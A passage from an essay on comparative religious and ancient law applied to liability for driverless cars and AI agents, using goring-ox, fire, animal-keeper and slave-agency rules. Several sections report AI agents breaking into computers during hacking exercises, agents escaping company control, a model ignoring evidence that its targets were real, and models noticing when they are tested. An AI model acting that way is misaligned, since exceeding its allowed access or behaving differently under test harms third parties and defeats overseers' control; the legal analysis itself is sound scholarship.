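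If the machine is a tool, the person using it is the direct cause of the harm, and under Article 257 he pays regardless of his conduct. According to research by Najlaa Ibrahim Barakat of Assiut University in Egypt, which Farhan reports, someone who uses a robot under his control to kill may even face retaliation, because the robot is like a knife in his hand. If the machine is independent, like the whale, the person behind it is only an indirect cause. He then pays if he transgressed, intended the harm or did something conducive to it, and a careful operator has a defence. Read literally, Article 256 might make an independent machine the doer that lacks discernment, which would leave the victim with a claim against something that owns nothing.

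Farhan could reply that punishment and compensation raise different questions. Punishment requires a guilty person, and the machine's independence makes it uncertain who that is, whereas compensation only requires someone to pay. This is a sensible policy, and the wording of his article supports it, since he calls punishment "somewhat ambiguous" and compensation "clear and unproblematic". But whether the car or its operator did the harm is a question of fact, and the answer cannot depend on which remedy the victim wants. A legislature can decree that the law will treat the machine as a tool whatever it really is, but then the whale is unnecessary, and somebody still has to choose between the operator and the programmer, which Farhan does not do.

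Some of his examples fit the comparison to a tool better. The 392 crashes he cites from American regulators involved driver-assistance systems, which leave a human driver in charge. In another example, an airline's chatbot promised a customer a nonexistent discount. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and lost. The airline was speaking to its customer through the chatbot, so its excuse resembled that of the killer in Mencius who blames his spear. A car that misjudges what is in front of it on a road its owner has never seen is harder to treat as a tool.

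### Body, property and fire in halakhah

Halakhah draws a different distinction, between damage a person does with his own body and damage done by his property. The Mishnah treats a person as "always forewarned", so he pays in full for what his body does, even by mistake. This includes damage by anything he sets moving with his own strength, so an archer who has let go of an arrow is as liable as if he had struck the target by hand. *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines* (Nevins, 2019), a responsum that the Conservative movement's law committee approved by 18 votes to none, describes a less direct case. If a stone that someone throws bounces and dislodges a second stone, which then does the damage, the harm comes from the "force of his force", and authorities disagree about whether he pays.

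The rabbis divide indirect harm into *grama* and *garmi*. A court can order payment for garmi but not for grama, though a person who causes harm through grama may still owe something in the eyes of Heaven. For instance, someone who burns a creditor's promissory note destroys paper that is worthless in itself but proves the debt, and Maimonides makes him pay the debt. The boundary between the two categories is notoriously unclear. According to Nevins, garmi generally requires damage that is direct, immediate and certain, and authorities dispute whether the payment is true compensation or a penalty to deter people from ruining their neighbours.

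Fiqh is often stricter than Jewish law about indirect harm. Under the Majalla, anyone who opens a neighbour's stable door must pay for the animal if it runs away. The Talmud lists breaking down a fence in front of a neighbour's animal among the acts that only Heaven punishes, although the discussion that follows limits this to a fence that was already rickety. In both cases the animal leaves by its own choice. The Ottoman jurists looked at whether the person had any right to open the door, while the rabbis gave more weight to how much of the loss the person caused.

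Fire is hard to classify as harm done by a person's body or by their property. Under Exodus, a person who lights a fire must pay for the neighbour's crops it burns. In Bava Kamma 22a, two third-century sages, Rabbi Yohanan and Resh Lakish, disagree about why. Rabbi Yohanan holds that fire counts as a person's arrows. Resh Lakish objects that an arrow travels by the archer's strength whereas fire travels by itself, so fire must count as property. Rabbi Yohanan answers that a flame, unlike property, has no substance.

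The Talmud tests these two theories of liability for fire with a dog that steals a cake with a live coal stuck to it and sets a haystack alight. If fire is property, as Resh Lakish holds, the dog's owner can object that the coal was not his. Resh Lakish therefore has to say that the dog tossed the coal, so its owner pays half the damage where the coal landed and nothing for the rest of the stack. A business that rents an AI model from another company is in much the same position as the dog's owner. If the AI agent commits a break-in, Resh Lakish's view would hold the company that owns the model liable to the victim. Rabbi Yohanan's view would hold whoever set the agent going liable, regardless of who owned it.

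The Talmud narrows the gap between treating a fire as the arrows of the person who lit it and treating it as his property. Suppose a wall would have stopped the fire but falls down for an unrelated reason. Rabbi Yohanan accepts that the fire no longer counts as the person's arrows. But if the person had time to rebuild the wall and did not, he still pays, because the fire is also his property and he failed to guard it. The remaining dispute is mostly about how much an injured person receives. If property injures someone, its owner pays only for the injury, but if a person's arrows do it, he also pays for pain, medical costs, lost time and humiliation. Maimonides follows Rabbi Yohanan and awards all five kinds of damages.

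A driverless car has substance and moves under its own power, so it fits Resh Lakish's description of property better than fire does. But the law follows Rabbi Yohanan on fire, and a rabbi could still compare starting the car to lighting a flame.

### Rabbis on the driverless car

Rabbis first had to decide how to treat someone who rides or drives, a debate Rabbi Ephraim Glatt traces in a column for Queens Jewish Link. The medieval authority known as the Rosh judged a case in which a man in a wedding procession rode too fast and badly injured the bridegroom's horse. He ruled that the rider had in effect done the damage with his own body. Rabbi Avraham Yeshaya Karelitz (1878–1957), known as the Chazon Ish, objected that the rider's horse did the damage. He reasoned that someone who pulls a wagon makes it an extension of himself, but someone who merely sits in it becomes part of the wagon.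 Later writers think that even he would treat an ordinary motorist like the person who pulls, since the motorist controls the car. A passenger in a driverless taxi is more like the person who sits in the wagon.

Most of the rabbis who have considered it would therefore exempt the passenger from liability. Yosef Sprung and Yisrael Meir Malka argued for this in the Israeli journal *Techumin* in 2018, and Nevins sets out their reasoning. The Chazon Ish had held people liable for cars and motor ploughs that they set in motion, even after they took their hands off the controls. Sprung and Malka reply that an autonomous car acts independently, in ways its user could not anticipate. They borrow a distinction from the medieval commentator Nahmanides, who likened an ox under the yoke to a tool in a craftsman's hand but held that a laden donkey walks of its own accord, even if it pays some attention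 to its driver. They also argue that the passenger's request is too remote to count as garmi.

Sprung and Malka also make a less convincing argument, based on two people running in a park. Both have permission to be there and know they may collide, so neither owes the other compensation unless one was reckless. Sprung and Malka expect people to accept driverless cars on the road in the same way. This may be fair between two cars, but according to Queens Jewish Link, the law makes a runner pay for colliding with someone walking in a public place, because running there is out of the ordinary. A car that fails to recognise a pedestrian may be more like that runner.

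Nevins is more reluctant to excuse the person who gives the order. He starts from agency and concludes that a machine without obligations or free will leaves liability with the human who appointed it. He then concedes that it may be unreasonable to make occupants pay for software they neither understand nor direct, and he praises Sprung and Malka's treatment of damages as "excellent". Earlier that year, before finishing the responsum, he was openly undecided. In *From Mishpatim to MobileEye. Who is Responsible?*, Nevins (2019) tentatively suggested that the person closest to the action should be at least partly responsible, and could then sue whoever had made the system defective. *From the Tree of Knowledge*, a paper on Jewish ethics and autonomous vehicles, similarly argues that natural persons should take ultimate moral responsibility for the choices of the artificial agents they employ,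 because treating the machine as a moral person would weaken their own growth as responsible people.

The owner is more exposed to liability than the passenger. In *The Next Frontier in Jewish Law*, a 2020 interview in Jewish Action, Rabbi Yosef Zvi Rimon recalls being asked who is liable after a self-driving vehicle killed someone. He classes the car as property that does damage, which suggests that its owner is responsible. The owner can object that someone else programmed it, but one can reply that he should have made sure the programming was sound. Rimon thinks the outcome depends on an older question about why owners must pay for damage their property does. If ownership itself makes them liable, the owner pays unless he can show that the circumstances were beyond his control. If owners are liable only for negligence, the victim's family must show that the owner was careless.

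Rabbi David Ohayon, answering a reader's question about a Tesla on the website Meshiv, distinguishes cars by their level of automation. A level 3 car drives itself but needs a human ready to take over. An owner who fails to supervise it must pay for the damage, just as he would for a fire he left unguarded. At levels 4 and 5, where no driver has to supervise, the owner and the operator in his view owe nothing under halakhah, so a driverless taxi company would owe nothing either. This is strange because Ohayon compares a moving car to a fire that burns everything in its path, and a person who designed a fire to burn without a watchman would still be liable for it. He does not discuss whether the maker should pay instead.

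The programmer is the hardest party to hold liable under Jewish rules on causation. Nevins doubts that garmi could cover someone whose algorithm fails in one of many millions of units, months or years after it was written. He compares this to a Talmudic case about a chicken that does damage with a string caught on its foot. The sages ask who owned the chicken, who owned the string and who tied the two together. With a car, so many people could be liable that each might escape by blaming the others. Nevins thinks there "must be" some doctrine of joint or several liability to prevent this, but he does not find one in the Talmud.

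None of these opinions binds a court, and they carry different weight. A committee voted on Nevins's responsum, while Rimon was speaking tentatively in an interview and Ohayon was replying to one reader on a site that warns against applying its answers to other cases.

### When the maker could not foresee the act

Matthias argues that manufacturers are not to blame for what their machines learn to do, because they could not have predicted it. How far that excuse works in Islamic law (fiqh) and Jewish law (halakhah) depends on how one classifies the machine.

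If the machine is a tool, the excuse that the harm was unforeseeable mostly fails. Under the Majalla, a person who directly causes damage must pay for it even if it was an accident, such as an unforeseen fall. Halakhah is nearly as strict about harm done with one's own body, though it makes some allowance for extraordinary events. If the machine is more like a whale or a spreading fire, foresight matters a good deal. The Majalla defines indirect destruction as an act that leads to the loss "in the normal course of events", so a freak result may not count. In halakhah, a person who lights a fire in a normally safe way is not fully liable if an unusual wind carries it to a neighbour's property.

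Applying the fire rule to a machine built to learn requires deciding what counts as an unusual wind. A medieval commentary, the *Nimukei Yosef*, explains that the law treats everything an arrow does as complete when the archer lets go, and treats fire the same way. By analogy, a maker should answer for what was foreseeable when it released the machine. The taxi's maker could not have known that the software would make an error about one particular pedestrian, but it did know that software trained on examples sometimes makes such errors, so on that view the error is an ordinary wind. Matthias's robot pet galloping into a child is a better candidate for an unusual wind, at least the first time it happens.

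In fiqh, someone who causes harm indirectly is liable only if they also transgressed. A carmaker is therefore not liable merely because the harm was foreseeable, and selling a licensed car is lawful. But under Article 926 of the Majalla, everyone uses the public road on condition that they do no avoidable harm, and a blacksmith whose sparks burn a passer-by's clothes must pay for the damage even though his trade is lawful. A licence to put cars on the road would likewise not excuse a mistake that the maker could reasonably have prevented.

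In the break-in case, the excuse gets weaker with each incident, as Kajunju argued. After Anthropic's disclosures, another company that gives a similar agent open internet access and a task that involves attacking computers would struggle to call the result unusual. If the company had no permission to reach the stranger's computers, it is also like the man who dug up the public road, who pays even though he intended no harm.

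The remaining case is an accident that careful people could neither foresee nor prevent. If the car is not a tool, its maker has committed no transgression and the harm lies outside the normal course of events, so the rules on cause give the pedestrian's family no claim against the maker in either system. They might still have a claim against whoever keeps the car. Ohayon also mentions that, according to some authorities, halakhah makes owners pay if state law does, because an owner who puts the car on the road knowing the law has accepted its terms.

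## Keepers of dangerous animals and vehicles

Even if the maker of a driverless car owes nothing for an accident, the victim's family may have a claim against whoever keeps the car. Rules about keepers are among the oldest surviving laws, and the best known concern an ox that gores. An ox is valuable and usually gentle, but it moves by itself and occasionally kills someone. Lawmakers therefore had to decide how closely an owner must guard his ox and what he owes if he fails to.

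### The goring ox from Eshnunna to Exodus

The earliest known rules come from Eshnunna, a city east of the Tigris that Hammurabi of Babylon conquered in the eighteenth century BCE. If one ox killed another there, the two owners divided the price of the live ox and the carcass of the dead one. If an ox killed a man, its owner paid only if the authorities of his ward had told him that it was a gorer and he had still not guarded it. He then owed 40 shekels of silver for a free man and 15 for a slave. St. Mary's University's *The Goring Ox* sets these sums beside Hammurabi's, which were 30 shekels for a free man and 20 for a slave, with nothing due for an ox that had given no sign of danger. (The older translation on intertextual.bible garbles this last rule, so that someone pushes the ox and kills it.)

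The goring-ox rules in Exodus 21:28–36 are so similar to those in other Near Eastern laws that Yaron (1966), in *The Goring Ox in Near Eastern Laws*, argued for links between the texts. Exodus is harsher when an ox kills a person. The community must stone the ox, and nobody may eat its meat. If the owner had been warned and did not keep the ox in, he deserves death too, though he may pay a ransom instead. If the victim is a slave, he pays 30 shekels. The same law applies if the victim is a child. *How Exodus Revises the Laws of Hammurabi* interprets this as a rejection of punishing the offender's own child in return.

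*The Goring Ox Again* (Jackson, 1974) explains the stoning of an ox that killed someone as a way to protect people, whereas some scholars think the Israelites held the ox guilty of murder. Biblical law left the execution of a murderer to the victim's relatives, who used whatever weapon they had. Stoning, by contrast, let a crowd deal with a danger from a distance. At Sinai, for instance, the Israelites were to stone any person or animal that touched the mountain, so that nobody had to lay a hand on the offender. Early herders may have just driven a dangerous ox into the desert. If Jackson is right, the stoning implied no verdict on the ox, much as a company can withdraw a dangerous AI model without deciding whether the model is to blame.

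The rabbis softened the owner's death sentence. The Aramaic paraphrase in hebrewbible.app's *Exodus 21:29 Targum* leaves his death to heaven, and Maimonides holds that paying the ransom clears him. A court can collect the ransom by force. The owner of an ox with no record of goring pays no ransom.

### Tam and mu'ad

The tractate Bava Kamma opens with four causes of damage: the ox, the pit, the fire and *maveh*, which the Talmud takes to mean either a grazing animal or a human being. The ox and the fire move but the pit does not, and of these three only the ox is alive. In the translation in Sefaria's *Seder Nezikin [Damages]*, all four are alike in that it is "their typical manner to cause damage" and the person responsible for them must guard them. These shared features let rabbis extend the law to things nobody imagined in antiquity.

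An ox can do damage by horn, tooth or foot. Tooth and foot mean eating and treading on things, which every animal does, so the owner pays in full from the first time, but only for damage on the victim's property and not on a public road. Goring, biting and kicking count as damage by horn. They are abnormal for an ox, and the owner's liability for them depends on the ox's record of such acts, even on a public road.

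An ox with no record of goring is *tam*, or innocuous. Its owner pays for half the damage, and the victim can collect only from the ox itself. An ox is *mu'ad*, or forewarned, once its owner has received a formal warning after repeated goring. The owner then pays for all the damage from his best property.

Suppose an ox worth 300 silver coins kills a prize bull worth 1,000, and the carcass is worthless. If the ox is tam, its owner is liable for half the loss, or 500, but only up to the value of the ox, so he hands it over and owes nothing more. If it is mu'ad, he owes the full 1,000. Maimonides gives a similar example, in which an ox worth 20 kills one worth 200 and leaves a carcass worth 100. The victim cannot insist on 50, half his loss, and has to take the ox.

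Rabbi Judah and Rabbi Meir, sages of the second century, disagreed about how an ox becomes mu'ad and how it becomes tam again. For an ox to become mu'ad, Judah required witnesses to gorings on three different days, while Meir accepted any three gorings. For it to become tam again, Judah required it to refrain from goring for three days, while Meir required that children be able to pet it and play with it safely. The commentator Bartenura, in *Mishnayos Bava Kamma Perek 2 Mishnah 4*, reports that the law follows Judah on becoming mu'ad and Meir on becoming tam again. An ox that gores a hundred times in one day is therefore still tam. The witnesses must also testify in court in front of the owner.

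An ox's goring record applies only to the behaviour that produced it. An ox known to gore other oxen is not mu'ad for people, and one that gores only on the Sabbath is still tam on weekdays. Maimonides describes an ox that is mu'ad for the sound of a ram's horn because it gored three times after hearing one. If the owner sells the ox or gives it away, it becomes tam again, but lending it out does not clear its record.

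### What guardians owe

The Mishnah recognises four kinds of guardian who may be left in charge of someone else's animal. They are an unpaid guardian, a paid one, a renter and a borrower. Each takes the owner's place and pays half or full damages depending on the animal's record. In a chapter translated in *Damages to Property*, Maimonides says an unpaid guardian has done enough if he shuts the animal behind a gate that can withstand an ordinary wind, while the other three need a gate that can withstand an unusually strong one.

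Liability depends heavily on what the owner disclosed. If someone borrows an ox believing it to be tam and it turns out to be mu'ad, the owner pays the entire damage. If the borrower knew that it tended to gore but not that a court had declared it mu'ad, each pays half. A business that rents an AI model is in a similar position to the borrower. By this rule, a developer that conceals its model's record would bear the whole loss, but could pass much of the risk to its customers by publishing the record.

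A guardian who hands the animal to a second guardian remains liable to the victim and has to recover the money himself. An owner who entrusts an ox to a minor or a mentally incompetent person is liable even if that person guards it extremely well. AI companies now use some models to watch others for misconduct. If a model lacks da'at, as nearly all rabbis assume, a company that relied only on such a monitor would be treated like an owner who entrusted his ox to a minor.

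*Mishnayos Bava Kamma Perek 4 Mishnah 9* records that the sages also disagreed about whether guarding a mu'ad ox well excuses its owner. Rabbi Meir held him liable even if he had tied the ox and locked the gate in the normal way. Rabbi Judah excused him, because under Exodus the warned owner is liable for failing to guard the ox. Rabbi Eliezer thought the only adequate safeguard was to slaughter it. The law follows Judah, with an odd result that Maimonides accepts in *Hilchot Nizkei Mamon Chapter 7*. If a properly secured ox breaks out and gores, the owner pays half the damages if it is tam and nothing if it is mu'ad. Bartenura disagrees and would still collect half for the mu'ad ox unless its owner had guarded it exceptionally well. Even so, the Talmud advises against keeping such an animal, because nobody should leave a hazard in his house (Sefaria, *Bava Kamma 46a*).

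### Riders, leaders and loose animals in fiqh

Islamic law, by contrast, presumes that nobody owes compensation for an injury done by an animal. The rule comes from a well-known saying of the Prophet, which is also the basis of Article 94 of the Majalla. The main exceptions apply when a person was in charge of the animal.

Under the Majalla, someone who rides, leads or drives an animal along a public road must pay if it collides with somebody or strikes with its head or a forefoot. He owes nothing for splashed mud or a kick from a hind leg, because he can't guard against these. If he takes the animal onto another person's land without permission, he pays for whatever it does there. He owes nothing if his horse bolts and he cannot hold it, or if an animal slips its halter and wanders onto someone else's land.

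Most schools add an exception for the night. After a camel got into a garden and ruined it, the Prophet ruled that owners of gardens must guard them by day and owners of livestock must guard their animals by night. Herders are therefore liable for damage their stray animals do at night, while farmers bear daytime losses. The Hanafi jurists behind the Majalla do not make this distinction, but they make the owner of a goring bull or a biting dog pay if he lets it loose after a neighbour has told him, even once and informally, to tie it up.

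Papers 4 and 7 from the Doha conference, which compare AI to a riding animal, rely on the exception for people in charge. If nobody counts as riding or leading a driverless taxi, the Prophet's maxim applies and the pedestrian's family receives nothing. The passenger sits where a rider would but does not control the taxi. The taxi company, which sends the car out and can stop it remotely, is more like someone driving an animal from behind, and would have to pay for a collision. In the break-in case, the company could argue that its agent had escaped its control, as an animal might. That argument is hard to accept if the company set the agent to attack computers and did not block its access to the internet.

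Jordan's Civil Code has separate rules for animals and machines, so it doesn't rely on an analogy between them. Whoever controls an animal is liable for the harm it does if he was careless. Under Article 291, anyone in charge of a machine must pay for the harm it does, except for harm that nobody could have guarded against.

### Marked animals and the escaped tiger in China

Under the Tang Code, keeping a dangerous animal carelessly was an offence even if the animal hurt nobody. The owner had to cut the horns of an animal that butted people, hobble one that kicked and crop the ears of one that bit. If he did not, or if he failed to kill a mad dog, he received forty blows with the light stick. If the animal then killed or injured someone, magistrates treated the case as an accident, and the owner paid a sum in copper to the victim's household. If he had set it loose on purpose, the punishment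 was one degree below that for killing or injuring someone in a fight. He was not punished if the victim had provoked the animal for no reason or was being paid to treat it. The Qing Code kept nearly the same rules.

The cropped ears warned strangers as well as the owner. Someone who encounters an AI agent online usually cannot tell which model it is or what that model has done before, so a duty to mark agents would serve the same purpose.

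The Tang Code required compensation when one animal harmed another. The owner of a dog that killed livestock paid the full loss, because dogs bite by nature and he should have controlled it. Owners of other animals paid half. The official commentary gives the example of an ox that gores to death a horse worth ten bolts of silk. The carcass is worth two bolts, so the loss is eight and the owner of the ox pays four. This rule resembles the half payment for a tam ox in Jewish law, but it has no cap and does not depend on the animal's record.

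For the ox worth 300 that kills a bull worth 1,000, the different laws produce these payments:

| Law | First attack | After a warning that the owner ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Eshnunna | 150 | No rule survives |
| Exodus, read literally | 150 | 1,000 |
| Mishnah | 300 | 1,000 |
| Majalla | 0 | 1,000 |
| Tang Code | 500 | 500 |

The 150 comes from dividing the price of the live ox. In *Mishnayos Bava Kamma Perek 3 Mishnah 9*, Rabbi Meir applied that verse to two oxen worth 200 each, where dividing the price gives the victim half his loss. This method doesn't give half the loss when the oxen differ in value, and the rabbis settled on half the loss as the general rule.

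In *Analects* 16.1, Confucius uses the escape of a dangerous animal to make a point about blame. The head of the powerful Ji family is about to attack a small dependent state. His official Ran You, a disciple of Confucius, protests that the chief wants the war but he and his colleague do not. Confucius replies that an official who cannot do his duty should resign, and asks whose fault it is when a tiger or a rhinoceros escapes from its cage. Commentators answer that it is the keeper's. On the usual reading, the Ji chief is the tiger, and the officials are at fault because restraining him was their job. By the same reasoning, a safety officer who knew that an AI model was dangerous and helped to release it could not use management's insistence as an excuse. However, the passage is about blame and does not help a court decide who should pay compensation.

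### Carts in the *Laws of Manu*

The *Laws of Manu* (8.290–298), in Georg Bühler's translation, lists ten cases in which nobody pays a fine for damage done by a cart. Nine involve broken equipment or sudden movements of the cart, such as a snapped nose-string, a broken axle or wheel, or a sideways turn. In the tenth, the driver has shouted "Make way".

Otherwise the fine depends on the driver's skill. If the cart leaves the road because the driver is incompetent, the owner pays 200 panas (a pana was a small coin), in effect for choosing him badly, and each passenger pays 100. If the driver is competent but careless, only he pays. The fine also rises with the victim's importance. A driver who kills a person is as guilty as a thief, killing a cow or a horse carries half that penalty, and the fine for killing a dog is one masha, a much smaller coin. These fines went to the king. A separate verse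 (8.288) requires anyone who damages another person's goods to satisfy the owner of the goods as well.

Manu's distinction between equipment and driver fits the taxi case well. Engineers found no broken part, so the exemption for equipment doesn't apply. The software was the driver and lacked the skill to recognise the pedestrian, so the owner would pay for having chosen it. The passenger would pay too, a result most rabbis reject. The rule also leaves a gap if the software normally drives well and made a single lapse, because it then resembles the competent but careless driver, who pays alone, and software has no money to pay with.

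### Whether the first incident is free

Rabbis who apply these categories to AI have not agreed on which one fits. Sefaria's *AI and Halachah*, a teaching sheet, has one group of students treat AI as a pit, another as an ox and a third as a fire. Jewish Vues' *AI and Bava Kamma* explains that the choice affects which losses must be compensated. The owner of a pit owes nothing for damaged equipment. A person who lights a fire owes nothing for things hidden from view, which might include the financial records that an AI agent alters. The article finds some merit in comparing an AI agent to an animal, because the agent acts independently, but also considers whether its intelligence makes it more like a servant.

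Treating the taxi like an ox would weaken the pedestrian's family's claim. If the taxi's mistake is an ordinary driving accident, it counts as damage by foot, and an owner owes nothing for that on a public road. If the mistake is abnormal, it counts as damage by horn, and the owner of a tam ox pays no ransom for a death. The stranger in the break-in case would have a stronger claim because the agent did its damage on his property. If such agents ordinarily go through any open door, their owner pays in full even for the first incident.

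The Mishnah treats the wolf, lion, bear, leopard and snake as forewarned even if they have never hurt anyone. Rabbi Elazar made an exception for tame ones, apart from the snake, but Maimonides did not. Jack Nelson's comparison of AI developers to a tiger's owner therefore differs legally from a comparison to an ox's owner, because an ox is presumed harmless at first. A company that trains a model to find and exploit security holes would struggle to argue that the same presumption applies to its model.

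The rules also fit poorly when a user deliberately turns an AI agent on someone. Sefaria's *A Mind of its Own*, a source sheet on autonomous vehicles, includes the *Shulchan Arukh*'s ruling on a man who sets someone else's dog on a third person. The man is liable only to heaven, not in a human court. The dog's owner pays half the damage, because the owner knew the dog would bite if provoked and should not have left it loose. Applied to AI, this ruling would make the company pay for the harm while the user who caused it owed nothing in court. The Tang Code is a better model because it punishes someone who deliberately sets an animal loose.

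### An incident report as a warning

The most useful part of animal law for AI is the rule that liability rises after a warning. A published incident report clearly gives the company notice. Under the Majalla, even an email from an outside researcher might be enough if it told the company to restrain the system. In these terms, California's allegation that OpenAI has repeatedly lost control of its agents is an argument that the agents are forewarned.

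A rabbinical court following the old procedure would be slower to agree, because it needs witnesses to attacks on three separate days. Anthropic's four incidents involved four different models, so on a strict count each model has attacked only once. Anthropic could also argue that it had told the models to attack. Maimonides does not treat oxen trained to fight for sport as mu'ad towards each other, and a court does not execute such an ox for killing a person, because the law in Exodus is about an ox that gores on its own initiative. This exception would support Anthropic's first account of the incidents, in which it mostly blamed the way it had set up the tests. The replays of the Mythos 5 run weaken this defence, because they suggest that the model itself tended to ignore evidence that its targets were real.

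A warning can be limited to particular circumstances, as with the ox that gores when it hears the ram's horn. If a model has broken out of hacking exercises, its owner has been warned about how it behaves in those exercises, but not about how it behaves when booking flights. A useful incident report would therefore describe what triggered the behaviour and what happened when the company repeated the test.

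Raising liability after a report could discourage companies from reporting. Halakhah partly avoids this problem because it classes the half payment for a tam ox as a fine, and an owner who confesses before witnesses come forward does not have to pay a fine. For a mu'ad ox the payment is compensation, and confession does not cancel it. Legislators could similarly reduce penalties for a company that reports its first incidents promptly, though someone would still need to compensate the victims.

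### New versions and many copies

AI companies replace their models every few months, and it is not obvious whether a new version inherits the old one's record. If the company has only adjusted the existing model, the closest comparison is an ox that has changed its behaviour. Meir's test is then the right one, because it puts the ox in front of children instead of only waiting for three days without an incident. A company would have to give the new model the same opportunity to misbehave that its predecessor took. Passing would still be weaker evidence for a model than for an ox, because AI models can sometimes tell that they are being tested and an ox cannot.

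A model trained from scratch is more like another ox from the same herd. Maimonides discusses a man whose oxen have killed people on three occasions, and each time the witnesses recognised the owner but not the animal. When one of his oxen kills a fourth person, he must pay the ransom even if nobody can show that it is the same ox, because he knew there was a killer in his herd and should have guarded them all. Anthropic, unlike those witnesses, knows which model did what. But the rule rests on the owner's knowledge, and a company that trains its models by similar methods has good grounds to expect similar faults. On that reasoning, the old model's record should apply to the new version until tests show that it doesn't share those faults.

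The rule that a sale clears an ox's record is harder to defend for AI. A new owner might handle an ox more gently, but a copied model behaves in much the same way no matter who downloads it. A buyer who has read the model's incident report has also been warned of the danger.

The strongest objection to the comparison is that copies of one model all fail in the same way. When one taxi misjudges a situation, the company learns about every car with the same software, whereas a farmer learns only about the ox that gored. Judah's three days would be far too long to wait, since thousands of cars could meet the same situation in an afternoon, and under his rule all their accidents that day would still not make the fleet mu'ad. The cap on damages would not work either, because an ox has a market price, but another copy of a model costs almost nothing to make, while the model as a whole may be worth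 billions. Limiting damages to the value of "the ox" would either leave the victim with almost nothing or set the limit too high to matter.

### An ox is not manufactured

The lower payment for a tam ox makes sense partly because its owner did nothing to make it gore and had no reason to expect it to. Farmers breed and train oxen, but they don't design them. The maker of an AI system chose the data and training that produced the system's behaviour, so the maker has a weaker claim to the same leniency.

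Ancient lawmakers were stricter about manufactured things than about animals. At Eshnunna, an owner who ignored a warning about his ox paid 40 shekels if it killed a man, but one who ignored a warning about a sagging wall faced a capital case before the king if it did the same. Hammurabi's laws put a builder to death if his badly built house collapsed and killed its owner, even if none of his houses had collapsed before. The distinction is sensible because a builder has more control over a wall than a farmer has over an ox.

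A learning machine falls somewhere between the wall and the ox, because its maker shapes its general tendencies but does not choose each act. The animal rules suit a taxi company or a business that rents a model, because neither trained the software and both can reasonably wait for some sign of danger before taking extreme precautions. The rules suit the developer less well. A company that both trains and runs a model should not be able to claim the leniency given to an ox owner for a fault that its training produced.

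## Slaves, servants and appointed agents

Ancient law allowed people to own slaves as well as oxen, but slaves, unlike oxen, could understand orders and bear grudges. Jurists had to decide whether a master was liable for his slave's actions in the same way as for his ox's. They also had to decide what changed when the person under orders was free and had agreed to act for someone else.

### The slave and the haystack

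The Mishnah presents the question about slaves as a dispute between the Sadducees and the Pharisees, two Jewish parties of the Second Temple period. In the translation in Posen Library's *Pharisees and Sadducees Debate Halakhah*, the Sadducees complain that the Pharisees make a man pay for damage done by his ox or donkey but not for damage done by his slave. They argue that he should be all the more liable for his slave, because he must see that his slave keeps the commandments but has no such duty for his ox.

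The Pharisees reply that a slave, unlike an ox, has understanding. They add that if masters had to pay for damage their slaves caused, a slave whose master had angered him could burn another person's stack of grain and make his master pay for it.

Rav Ashi, a Babylonian sage who died in the early fifth century, repeats this worry in the tractate Bava Kamma of the *Babylonian Talmud*, saying that such a slave could cost his master money every day. The Talmud mentions slaves here because a goring ox also means to do harm, which might suggest that its owner should be exempt, as a slave's master is. Rav Ashi's reason does not exempt the ox's owner, because it applies only to a being that knows who will have to pay.

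The Steinsaltz Center's *Bava Kamma 4a-b* (2016) explains that commentators disagree about why a master is exempt from paying for damage his slave does. Many accept Rav Ashi's reason and conclude that the Torah itself would make the master pay, but that the sages exempted him for the good of society. Others hold that the master was never liable, because the slave thinks for himself and answers for his own acts. Maimonides rules that a slave who gains his freedom and has money must pay for the damage he did while enslaved. Unlike a child, the slave had understanding at the time and lacked only money.

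An AI company could not easily use either reason. To rely on the first, it would have to argue that its model has understanding (da'at), as the slave did, which nearly all rabbis deny. If it won that argument, the victim would have a claim against a model that may never own anything. Rav Ashi's reason protects a master from blackmail by a person whose mind he cannot change. A company can retrain its model or shut it down, so it needs this protection much less. The rule was also hard on the neighbour, who had no part in the quarrel between master and slave and might never be compensated, because the slave first had to become free and solvent.

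### Offences and debts of slaves in fiqh

Muslim jurists held a master liable for loss or injury his slave caused, but only up to a limit. Malik ibn Anas, the eighth-century jurist after whom the Maliki school is named, records the practice of Medina in the chapter *Wills and Testaments* of his law book, the *Muwatta*. If a slave steals or ruins something or injures somebody, the claim is "against the slave's person" and cannot exceed his price. The master can pay for the loss and keep the slave, or surrender him and owe nothing more.

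Suppose a slave worth 300 silver coins ruins goods worth 1,000. The master can hand the slave over to the victim, which costs the master 300 and leaves the victim 700 short. If the goods were worth only 100, the master would presumably pay the 100. His liability is capped at the slave's value, much as an owner's liability for a tam ox is capped in halakhah. Jurists noticed that harm by slaves resembled harm by animals and buildings. Ta-Ha Publishers' *Mukhtaṣar al-Qudūrī* (2010), a translation of an eleventh-century Hanafi manual, places offences by slaves between offences by riding animals and the collapse of leaning walls.

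Some slaves also ran businesses. Akyüz and Hacak's *İslâm Hukukunda Ticari Bir Figür Olarak Tacir Köle (el-Abdu'l-Me'zûn)*, a Turkish article from December 2025, describes slaves whose masters licensed them to trade. The master gave the slave capital or set him up in a particular line of work, and the slave made contracts in his own name. The practice was common enough for the tenth-century jurist al-Tahawi to draft a model contract for it. Two jurists of other schools discussed it alongside business partnerships, probably because both are ways to invest idle capital.

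In the ninth-century collection *Musannaf Ibn Abi Shaybah*, the early jurist Ibrahim al-Nakha'i holds that when a licensed slave goes bankrupt, the debt falls on the slave himself. The master may sell him and divide the price among the creditors, but owes them nothing more. Under a report in Thaqalayn, an online library of Shia traditions, the master owes the debt only if he had permitted the slave to borrow. Otherwise, the slave works it off.

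Akyüz and Hacak see an early form of limited liability here, though the slave never became a full legal person, and they suggest that these rules could inform the debate about AI. A company might give a purchasing agent a fixed fund and tell sellers that they can claim only against that fund. This seems fair to sellers, who can refuse those terms or charge more, but it would be unfair to the stranger in the break-in case, who agreed to nothing. Malik's rule did cap strangers' claims, but it gave them a slave they could sell. A copy of an AI model would be worth almost nothing to them, so the company would have to put up money instead.

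A deeper problem with the analogy concerns the source of the slave's capacity to trade. Akyüz and Hacak cite the fifteenth-century Hanafi jurist Ibn al-Humam, for whom a licensed slave acts by a capacity he always had, because he can speak and has a discerning mind. Slavery suspended this capacity, and the master's permission lifted the suspension. A company's permission can do the same for an AI agent only if the agent already has such a capacity. A functionalist could answer that current models do speak and, to some extent, discern, but the jurists were describing a human being, who has a dhimma from birth.

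### Why slavery is a poor model for AI

Nevins pauses his discussion of these sources to acknowledge that ancient slavery and the common comparison of women to slaves are offensive. He also notes that forms of slavery persist today, including in democratic countries. The Talmudic rabbis take the hierarchy for granted and consider only its consequences for the law of agency.

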